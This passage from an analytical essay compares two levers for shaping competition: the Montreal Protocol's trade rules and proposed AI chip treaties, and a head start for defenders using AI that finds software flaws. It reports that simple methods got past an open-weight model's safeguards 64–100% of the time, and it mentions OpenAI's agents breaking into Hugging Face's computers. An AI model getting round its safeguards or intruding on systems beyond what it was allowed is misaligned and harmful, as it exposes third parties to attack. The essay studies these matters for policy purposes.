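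The treaty also restricts trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members later banned imports from them of certain products that contain CFCs. They can exempt a non-member that proves it complies with the treaty's limits. When members add a new chemical to the treaty, a country that rejects the addition counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical.

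Developing countries had less reason to join. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90% of its CFCs. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person. In 1990 members added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the agreed extra costs of compliance for poorer ones.

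Finally, the treaty could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from members that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. Until then, nobody had to cut anything or give up any trade. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

### Why joining pays once enough others have joined

The economist Scott Barrett has made the best-known argument for why this worked. No court or police force can make a sovereign state keep its promises, so a treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each country finds it in its own interest to join and comply. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) that protecting the ozone layer resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by leaving the work to others, but all end up worse off when every country does so. But if members refuse to trade with non-members, each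 country prefers to join once enough others have.

An invented example shows how this happens. It uses a simplified form of Barrett's model, which lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out. There are 101 countries. Giving up CFCs lowers a country's payoff by 10 but raises every country's payoff, including its own, by 1. Without a trade ban, joining leaves a country 9 worse off no matter how many others have joined. So no country joins, and each gets 0. If all had joined, each would have got 101 − 10 = 91.

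Now suppose members stop trading with non-members, and each lost trading partner lowers a country's payoff by 0.25. Whether or not a country joins, it loses its trade with every country that made the opposite choice.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | −34 | 0 |
| **40** | 16 | 30 |
| **68** | 51 | 51 |
| **80** | 66 | 60 |
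| **100** | 91 | 75 |

If $z$ other countries have joined, a country gains $0.5z - 34$ by joining rather than staying out, so joining is better only when more than 68 others have joined.

The trade ban makes full membership stable, but the original bad state, in which no country joins, is stable too, because a country that joins alone still loses. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude more generally that linking trade to a public good can at best create a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others do. The treaty changes the payoffs, but its success still depends on how many countries join at the start.

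The threshold for entry into force helps with this. If the treaty in the example takes effect only when 70 countries have ratified it, each of them has 69 other members from the first day and is already better off inside the treaty than outside. A country that ratifies early loses nothing while it waits. Montreal's threshold depended mainly on consumption, which makes sense because outsiders lose more when a few large markets close to them than when many small ones do.

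Payments also lower the number of members needed to make joining worthwhile. If the fund gives each new member 4, joining is worthwhile once more than 60 others have joined. Barrett doubts that payments alone can achieve much, since somebody has to make the rich countries pay. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India at first resisted joining, when it was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs. It joined in 1992, after members had agreed to create the fund.

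A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders might not believe the threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that this threat was credible because of *leakage*. If members cut production but kept trading with outsiders, factories would move to non-member countries, undoing the cuts and taking business from members' companies. Members therefore had their own reason to carry out the ban.

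Barrett writes that they never had to impose it. This fits the argument but also makes it hard to test, because the record would look much the same if countries had joined for other reasons.

### Membership and emissions

Twenty-four countries agreed to the treaty in 1987 (*Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*). By 2000 it had 170 members (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*). It now has 198, and 174 of them have also accepted the 2016 Kigali Amendment (VnEconomy 2026, *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc*). That amendment limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the banned chemicals. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

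Members have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025).

Those dates may be too optimistic because the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators assumed that this use would decline and that only 0.5% of the chemicals would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study which found that the use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% escaped. At current rates, they could delay recovery by about seven years.

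Funding for poorer countries is also shrinking. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that they would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the fund for 2027 to 2029, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, as VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports. That is 28% less than the $965 million for the previous three years.

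### The factories that went back to CFC-11

By 2010, countries were reporting that they had stopped producing CFCs. Although old foam and cooling equipment would keep leaking CFC-11, one of the main types, its concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster. But by 2013 its decline had slowed, which pointed to new, unreported production (NOAA, 2021). Scientists published the finding in 2018.

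Measurements from remote places could show that emissions had risen, but not exactly where. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to narrow down the source. The extra gas came mainly from the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei, where annual emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase, according to Chemistry World's *China identified as source of unexpected rise in CFC emissions*. The Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times had meanwhile traced some of the emissions on the ground, CHEManager reports.

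Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 26% between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their average for 2008 to 2012. The study *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* found that the world had probably avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because scientists reported the problem promptly and Chinese industry and officials acted on it. Some of the illegally made CFC-11 is still in products and will leak out over the coming years.

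The treaty's trade ban was no use against these factories, because China was a member. The ban gives governments a reason to join, but a factory owner compares the price of CFC-11 with the price of the permitted alternative and the risk of inspection. Compliance recovered after this disturbance, as it should at a peak, but it did so because people were measuring the air and someone acted on the results. Changed payoffs evidently need to be maintained. *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (Science News, 2019) quotes an atmospheric scientist who had not worked on the study as saying that the case showed "the need for verification and continued vigilance".

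### Was success likely anyway?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the ozone problem was never a prisoner's dilemma. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites these estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | United States cuts CFCs alone | All members follow the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits to the United States** | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| **Costs to the United States** | 21 | 21 |
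| **Net benefits** | 1,352 | 3,554 |

Even if no other country had acted, each dollar the United States spent would have brought it about $65 in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The exact figures are debatable, but no systematic analysis at the time found that the treaty was against the US interest.

The United States had begun cutting its use of CFCs long before the treaty. Worried consumers cut their demand for spray cans by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned most CFC sprays. This changed the payoffs for American chemical companies, which now had less to lose from an international treaty and more to gain from finding substitutes. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had fought regulation, but it backed international limits in 1986 after American producers had made progress on substitutes. Britain, whose main producer was Imperial Chemical Industries, resisted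 longer. The company later saw a market in substitutes too, and by 1990 Europe was pressing for a complete phase-out.

Barrett accepts that the initial conditions were "unusually favourable". The companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the old one. Suppose that in the example, 69 of the 101 countries gain so much from their own cuts that they would join even if no other country did. The other 32 then always face more than 68 members, so they also gain by joining, and the bad state is no longer stable. On a single-peaked landscape like this, the treaty mostly speeds up what would have happened anyway.

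But the estimates Sunstein cites also show why the United States needed other countries. Without controls, about half of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2100. If the United States had acted alone, the loss would still have been 49%, because other countries' emissions were growing. Under the treaty, the loss would be 1.2%. Sunstein agrees that some countries would have cut less, or nothing, without an agreement.

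Cheap substitutes were also partly a result of the treaty. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) points out that members ban a chemical once an alternative exists, so a company that invents an alternative can expect a market for it. The two explanations are compatible if American self-interest explains why the early members joined, and the trade threat and the fund explain why many of the rest did. A single treaty cannot show how much each contributed.

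The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, had neither advantage. Influential studies suggested that the United States would lose more than it gained even if everyone complied, and it never ratified the treaty. The treaty set no limits for developing countries, and its limits for rich countries covered only 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 in the next period, but it could offset this penalty by demanding a generous new limit before agreeing to that period. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25% above it. Copying Montreal's trade ban would also have been difficult, because making almost any product releases some greenhouse gas. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, argues that greenhouse gases come from a much broader range of activities than the chemicals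 Montreal restricted, and that this difference matters more than Sunstein allows.

### A similar treaty for AI

People who want to limit AI by treaty have taken up the idea. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, names the Montreal Protocol as one precedent. Most of their proposals would control advanced computer chips, because developers need thousands of them to build a leading model, and the chips are expensive and specialised.

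The closest parallel to Montreal's trade rule is Article VI of a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which would let members sell AI chips and the machines that make them to one another, but not to non-members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would also restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips.

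Such a treaty might need fewer early members than Montreal did. In the invented example, all trading partners count equally, but only a few countries supply the most advanced chip-making machines and optics. If those countries joined first, staying out could be expensive from the start. Few countries can build the most powerful AI, too. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though depending on the problem, three can be too many or 200 few enough.

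Members would also have to check on one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that they locate existing chips, track new ones and let inspectors into data centres. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The draft treaty's *Article VII* suggests limiting how fast chips can exchange data, so that they could run existing models but not train new ones.

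Outsiders may manage without the best chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers adapt to limits on chips, and gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built a highly competitive model through better use of memory and artificially generated training data. A developer might also spread its work over many small sites. For example, 625 unmonitored sites with 16 chips each would hold 10,000 chips. The draft treaty's *Article VIII* therefore restricts research into training methods that are more efficient or that work across scattered computers. Inspectors would find it much harder to check what researchers are thinking about than to count chips.

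Countries might also join an AI treaty, stock up and leave. Members of the Montreal Protocol can withdraw on a year's notice after four years, but would gain little beyond the right to make an outdated chemical. A country that left an AI treaty would keep its chips and chip factories. The draft treaty is therefore stricter about selling chip-making machines than about selling chips, which last only a few years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses shared export controls and a register of chip owners, but says it seems difficult to protect shared controls against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

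This risk is greatest with China, whose membership matters most. It has faced American chip controls in some form since October 2022, so a threat to withhold chips gives it little new reason to join. The treaty would have to offer it better access to chips, and those chips would make it more dangerous if it left.

An AI treaty may lack two of Montreal's advantages altogether. Scientists found the CFC-11 by sampling the air about 1,000 kilometres away, without anyone's permission, whereas even a satellite image that reveals a data centre can't show what its chips are computing. The second advantage was that a refrigerator works about as well with another gas, so DuPont could expect to sell the replacement. AI companies that gave up building more powerful models would have no obvious substitute to sell. A country that gave them up alone might also fall behind its rivals, whereas the United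 States gained far more than it lost by cutting CFCs alone.

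## Giving defenders first use of AI that finds software flaws

Defensive technology can change payoffs without the agreement of legislators or governments, which laws and treaties require. When software makers fix *vulnerabilities*, the flaws that let attackers into a system, they make attacks less rewarding, much as a stronger lock makes burglary less rewarding.

### When an attack pays

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $p$, brings the attacker a gain worth $V$ and costs $C$, counting the risk of punishment. It is worth making when

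$$pV > C.$$

Defence lowers an attack's chance of success, $p$, or raises the attacker's cost, $C$. If a company's data is worth $100,000 to a thief and breaking in takes $20,000 of skilled labour, an attack pays only when its chance of success is above 20%. If AI can do the same work for $200, that threshold falls to 0.2%. To deter thieves only by lowering $p$, the company would have to make it a hundred times lower than before.

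The political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the *offence-defence balance* in 1998 as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $3 for every $1 the defender spends, a country can hold out against a neighbour with twice its budget.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned this idea into a general strategy in the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin calls it *d/acc*, for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. It means speeding up the technologies that help people protect themselves, such as secure software, air filtering against disease, and tools that let social media users add corrections to misleading posts. Bostrom's tax on pure competitors needed a world power to enforce it, but Buterin hopes good defences will let many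 independent groups survive without one, as mountains helped Switzerland do.

In his review *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepts that defences may come too late if powerful AI arrives within a few years. He therefore also proposes legal liability for the damage AI does. If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give defenders time. Both measures need the kind of agreement that defensive technology was supposed to make unnecessary.

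### Who got Mythos first

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back until June 2026, could find software vulnerabilities and build working attacks on them by itself. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software access to the model through Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026). In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

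Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities after one month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total.

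It gave fuller figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. By 22 May the serious flaws, meaning those of high or critical severity, stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| **Serious by the model's own estimate** | 6,202 |
| **Of these, checked by experts** | 1,752 |
| **Confirmed as real and serious** | 1,094 |
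| **Reported to the people who maintain the software** | 530 |
| **Fixed** | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that nobody had checked first, because some maintainers preferred that. If experts confirm the rest at the same rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and serious, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of those. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

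The count was taken early, and Anthropic expected many more fixes. By the autumn the pace had clearly risen. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. Neither figure measures how much of this was due to Glasswing.

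Fixing most of the flaws may achieve little, because an attacker needs only one. If a system has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each, the attacker will find at least one 99% of the time. That chance is still 92% after the defenders fix half the flaws. It drops to 40% when they have fixed 90 and to 5% when they have fixed 99, so most of the benefit comes at the end. Fixing flaws helps more if attackers' AI tends to find the same flaws as the defenders' AI, because the defenders will already have fixed the ones that attackers would have found.

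### How long the head start lasted

Defenders keep their advantage until attackers can freely use a similar model, so a general release with safeguards does not end it. The usual marker of that point is the release of a similar *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and modify.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two groups use different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap grew over the summer.

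Defenders' lead with Mythos Preview lasted less than five months, by Anthropic's reckoning. The Chinese company Zhipu AI released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August, and in September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post for Anthropic, that models similar to Mythos had "now arrived". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that on one test of building attacks against part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano and colleagues could get around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple methods. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open models, but Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity.

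Some attackers may have been closer behind than the release dates suggest. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, warned that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. Finding a known flaw again is easier because the researchers know roughly where to look. Still, the agency concluded that it was no longer safe to assume that attackers were many months behind.

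### Six months is long for one fix and short for thousands

The time available is more than enough to fix a single flaw. The serious bugs that Mythos found took two weeks to fix on average. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can update first. At that pace, a flaw found on the first day would become public after about two months, or after about four and a half months if the fix took almost the full 90 days that the convention allows.

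The difficulty is the backlog of unfixed flaws. If maintainers could fix 500 serious flaws a month, they would need almost eight months to fix the estimated 3,900 in open-source projects, which is longer than the head start. Anthropic was still scanning, so the total was going to rise.

Companies that fix their own code can move faster because they don't have to wait for an outside volunteer to read a report, agree with it and write a patch. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

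A fix then has to reach people's machines, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced a working attack for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If half of the remaining users installed an update each week after its release, 12.5 million people would still be using the vulnerable version after four weeks.

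The six-month lead doesn't help with this last stage, because the fix itself gives attackers the information they lacked. Only delivering the fix faster helps. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in their connected systems within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### A $168 break-in

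In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, without deliberately leaving a way in. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI expected no public model to beat it in 2026. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

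The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. Automatic protection was running, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One of Windows' defences was off, the software lacked the updates issued since September, and a misconfigured router gave the models more access than AISI intended. The network was small and had none of the cloud services most companies use. Even so, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it may have been more secure than many real networks.

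The $168 therefore covers only the computing. A real criminal also has to sell the stolen data and avoid arrest. If that costs the thief in the earlier example $5,000, an attack on data worth $100,000 pays only when its chance of success is above about 5%, instead of 0.2%. As break-ins get cheaper, the risk of being caught makes up more of the attacker's total cost. Defenders then have more reason to invest in spotting intruders, which AISI's test left out.

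Criminals also can't buy the version that AISI tested. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, which obliges the company to add safeguards before release. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model can earn that rating by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. Someone who could make 20 independent attempts would still have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI could prevent this by noticing the attempts and closing the account, but a developer can't cut off someone who has downloaded a model.

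Haigh expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a lag of six to seven months would put this in May or June. Until then, developers can let defenders use these abilities on their own networks. Anthropic already lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards.

### Whether attackers gain more in the end

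Early evidence on real attacks is mixed. At the beginning of November, British experts had seen more flaws being discovered but no matching rise in their exploitation. But the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that increase may come from victims recognising AI's involvement more often. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without Glasswing.

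The long-run case for defence is fairly good. A defender who fixes a flaw can protect every copy of a program, and a developer can search new code for flaws before releasing it. If the developer has a better model than the attackers, the attackers should find little that the developer missed. Anthropic expects software to become far safer for this reason, though it considers the transition dangerous.

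Giving defenders first use only works if they keep getting the better model first. Each new generation of models can find flaws that the last one missed, so a single head start wears off. The head start in 2026 also depended on which company reached this level of ability first. If a company that publishes its weights immediately had got there first, defenders would have had no private lead. Strengthening defence changes the payoffs of competition, but in this case it needed a favourable starting point.

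Old systems are a harder problem. Computer Weekly reports a warning from the NCSC that some are no longer supported and can't receive fixes, so their owners have to bring them back into support or replace them. A hospital with an expensive scanner that depends on such a system may do neither for years. Attackers can choose their targets, so better protection for large companies may lead them to attack places like this more often. But fixes to widely used software also protect small organisations that install them.

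Better security also does little to change the race between AI developers. In the race game, a hasty developer still beats a careful one to the prize. Secure software can limit the damage if a hasty developer's AI agents try to break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. That helps others, but it doesn't make careful development more rewarding, and it could make haste look more acceptable.

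### Biology and persuasion

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangerous abilities from its measurements of the cyber gap. Software is an unusually good case for defence because a fix costs almost nothing to copy, whereas a new vaccine has to go through trials and production, and people may decline to take it. Open models are also no more cautious about biology than about cyberattacks. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of its tasks involving cyberattacks or biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

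The air filters that Buterin favours would help against many airborne germs, including unidentified ones. Unlike software fixes, they don't depend on a head start, but somebody has to pay for them for each building. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. In October AISI reported that this worked well on open-weight models of proteins, but that further training by users might undo it.

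Persuasion is harder still, because people don't agree on what counts as a vulnerability in a human mind. Someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument hasn't malfunctioned. An AI that shielded people from manipulation would have to decide which arguments they should hear, and whoever controlled it would gain a powerful means of persuasion.

### What strong defence preserves

William MacAskill's essay for Forethought discusses *defence-dominance*, a situation in which holding territory, resources or power is much easier and cheaper than taking them. If defence succeeded completely, in software and every other domain, $pV$ would be below $C$ for every possible attack, so nobody would gain by attacking. Every division of power would then be stable against conquest, however unequal. In landscape terms, each possible division would be a separate peak, and the world would stay on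 the one where it started.

Defenders' advantages have been temporary so far. Castles and trenches protected people until somebody invented a way to overcome them. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could make a defensive advantage last, most plausibly in space, if star systems turn out to be very hard to conquer. The first claims to star systems could come surprisingly early, since he estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy.

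How people allocate the star systems would then matter a great deal. If whoever reaches a system first owns it, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins could hold on to almost everything, and if the systems are auctioned, the richest groups could do the same. Owners might later trade some systems or give them away, but the result would still depend heavily on who owned what at the start. MacAskill leaves open whether such a world would be good or bad overall.

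Something similar could happen on Earth if software became almost impossible to break into. Hospitals and elected governments would be safer, but so would a dictator's surveillance system or a company that already controlled most of the world's powerful AI. Strong defences would not stop a fast-growing rival, such as one of Bostrom's pure competitors, from taking whatever is still unclaimed. But they would make existing holdings permanent, so the better this way of changing the payoffs works, the more the outcome depends on who holds power when it takes effect.

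## What the cases share, and which lever holds up when the landscape is unknown

Founding rules, laws, a treaty and a head start for defenders have all had some time to work, and biology and history offer comparable cases.

| Case | What changed | Did it last? | What undid it or kept it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bacteria with different pasts** | Starting point | Hardly at all for fitness, better for cell size | Selection acted on fitness, to which cell size was only weakly related |
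| **Bombed Japanese cities** | Starting point | No, they regained their relative sizes within about 20 years | The old locations were still good, and people went back |
| **Berlin's air hub** | Payoffs, for about 40 years | Yes, the hub stayed in Frankfurt after reunification | Moving it back would have cost too much |
| **OpenAI's founding rules** | Starting point | The nonprofit kept control, but the profit cap went | Investors and rivals made the cap expensive, while two attorneys general defended control |
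| **Anthropic's promise to pause** | Starting point | Until February 2026 | Rivals had not bound themselves in the same way |
| **AI laws** | Payoffs | Too early to tell | New York cut its fines by 90%, and Congress may override state laws |
| **Montreal Protocol** | Payoffs | Yes, with one serious lapse | Scientists detected secret production, and China acted |
| **Early access to Mythos** | Payoffs to attackers | Less than five months | Open-weight models caught up |

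Competition wore down founding rules when they burdened a company but not its rivals. Differences lasted when they hardly affected success, as with cell size, or when reversing them was expensive, as with the move to Frankfurt. Changes to payoffs failed when legislators weakened them, factory owners evaded them, or attackers caught up. The Montreal Protocol held because people maintained it.

The air hub is an exception, because its effect continued after 1990 without needing any maintenance. OpenAI's nonprofit control is another, because officials outside the race helped this starting point survive. Eight cases, most of them well known for being unusual, can't show how often either lever works.

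Cases where only the payoffs changed are also hard to find. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created one with AI agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In each run, 20 agents did arithmetic with five-digit numbers. All of them used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, with slightly different instructions. Every answer earned 100 units. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors were free, but each token (a short piece of text) that an agent wrote cost 1 unit. New agents with altered copies of a profitable agent's instructions replaced those that went bankrupt.

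After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors and fallen from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for text. Results from the two sets of ten runs did not overlap. The agents never learned the payment rule and had no memory, so they could not have been scheming. Every run began from the same basic instruction, so payoffs alone drove the populations to opposite results. But for the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a different starting instruction would have led to a different result under the same payoffs, which someone choosing between the two strategies needs to know.

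### A choice with invented numbers

Suppose AI competition has either several peaks, some good and some bad, or a single bad peak. (A single good peak would need neither lever.) Let $\pi$ be the chance that there are several peaks. The numbers in this example are invented.

If the landscape has several peaks, a good start leads to a good outcome with probability $a = 0.6$. If it has only one peak and that peak is bad, a good start always fails. Choosing the starting point therefore succeeds with overall probability $\pi a$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the landscape has several peaks.

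The payoff lever succeeds fully with probability $f$, and the good outcome is then the only stable one. If it fails, competition may still reach a good peak by default when there is one, with probability $d = 0.3$. Its overall chance is

$$f + (1-f)\,\pi d.$$

Changing the payoffs is the better choice when

$$f > \frac{\pi(a-d)}{1-\pi d}.$$

At $\pi = 0.5$ this means an $f$ above about 18%, and at $\pi = 0.9$ above about 37%. Even someone certain that there are several peaks should prefer the payoff lever if $f$ is above 43%. These thresholds are all well below the 60% that a good start achieves on a rugged landscape. This is because a failed law still leaves the default chance of a good outcome, while a good start achieves nothing if the only peak is bad.

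Someone who can't assign a value to $\pi$ could use *minimax regret*. The regret of a choice is how much worse it does than the best choice for the actual landscape. The rule is to pick the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | Good outcome if one bad peak | Good outcome if several peaks | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point, when $f$ = 0.25** | 0% | 60% | 25 points |
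| **Payoffs, when $f$ = 0.25** | 25% | 47.5% | 12.5 points |
| **Starting point, when $f$ = 0.1** | 0% | 60% | 10 points |
| **Payoffs, when $f$ = 0.1** | 10% | 37% | 23 points |

Minimax regret favours payoffs when $f$ is 0.25 and the starting point when $f$ is 0.1. The switch comes at about 0.18, the same as for $\pi = 0.5$, because with two options and two possible landscapes, each favouring a different option, minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating the landscapes as equally likely. So the rule doesn't really avoid guessing $\pi$. A more pessimistic rule, which compares only each option's worst result, favours payoffs whenever $f$ is above zero.

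Decision theorists speak of *deep uncertainty* when people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method for such cases, in which analysts use computers to test each strategy against a very large number of possible futures instead of predicting which one will happen. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive for problems like climate change.

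A small version of this test keeps $\pi$ at 0.5 and varies $a$ from 0.4 to 0.8 and $d$ from 0.1 to 0.3. The value of $f$ at which changing payoffs becomes the better choice then ranges from 6% to 37%. A law with a 40% chance of full success is therefore better than a good start for all these values of $a$ and $d$, while a law with a 5% chance is worse for all of them.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine a related rule, *robust satisficing*, which favours the option that does well enough across the widest range of futures. Which option it favours can depend heavily on what counts as enough. When $f$ is 0.25 and the standard is a 20% chance of a good outcome, the payoff lever passes on both landscapes and a good start passes only on the rugged one. If the standard is 50%, a good start still passes on the rugged landscape, but the payoff lever passes on neither.

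The most important factor is therefore how likely a strong enough change of payoffs is. The fines in today's AI laws are too small to decide a race for a large prize, so $f$ is the chance that governments adopt and enforce much stronger measures. The Montreal Protocol succeeded, but it had cheap substitutes, which AI lacks. OpenAI's profit cap lasted six and a half years and Anthropic's original promise about two and a half, so 60% may be too high for a good start. An $f$ between 10% and 25% seems plausible, and the answer changes within that range.

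### When a law only half works

The example assumes that changing the payoffs either works fully or does nothing. In the race game, a penalty too small to guarantee safety could still make safety stable, which turned a single bad peak into two peaks. Suppose the landscape has one bad peak, and changing the payoffs has a 10% chance of full success and a 30% chance of this partial success. After partial success, the good outcome follows 30% of the time by default and 60% with a good start.

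Changing the payoffs then gives a 19% chance of a good outcome by itself and 28% together with a good start, while a good start by itself still gives no chance. So founding values can be worth having even on a landscape with one bad peak, provided somebody else is working on the law.

A partial change can also do harm. Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for text, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. Models get more sums right when they write out the steps, and across 1,751 agents the correlation between accuracy and the amount of text was 0.82. Similarly, a law that fined developers for every incident they reported might reduce the number of incidents they looked for. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose two traits whose link researchers already understood, but legislators often won't know which traits will change together.

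### How both levers wear out

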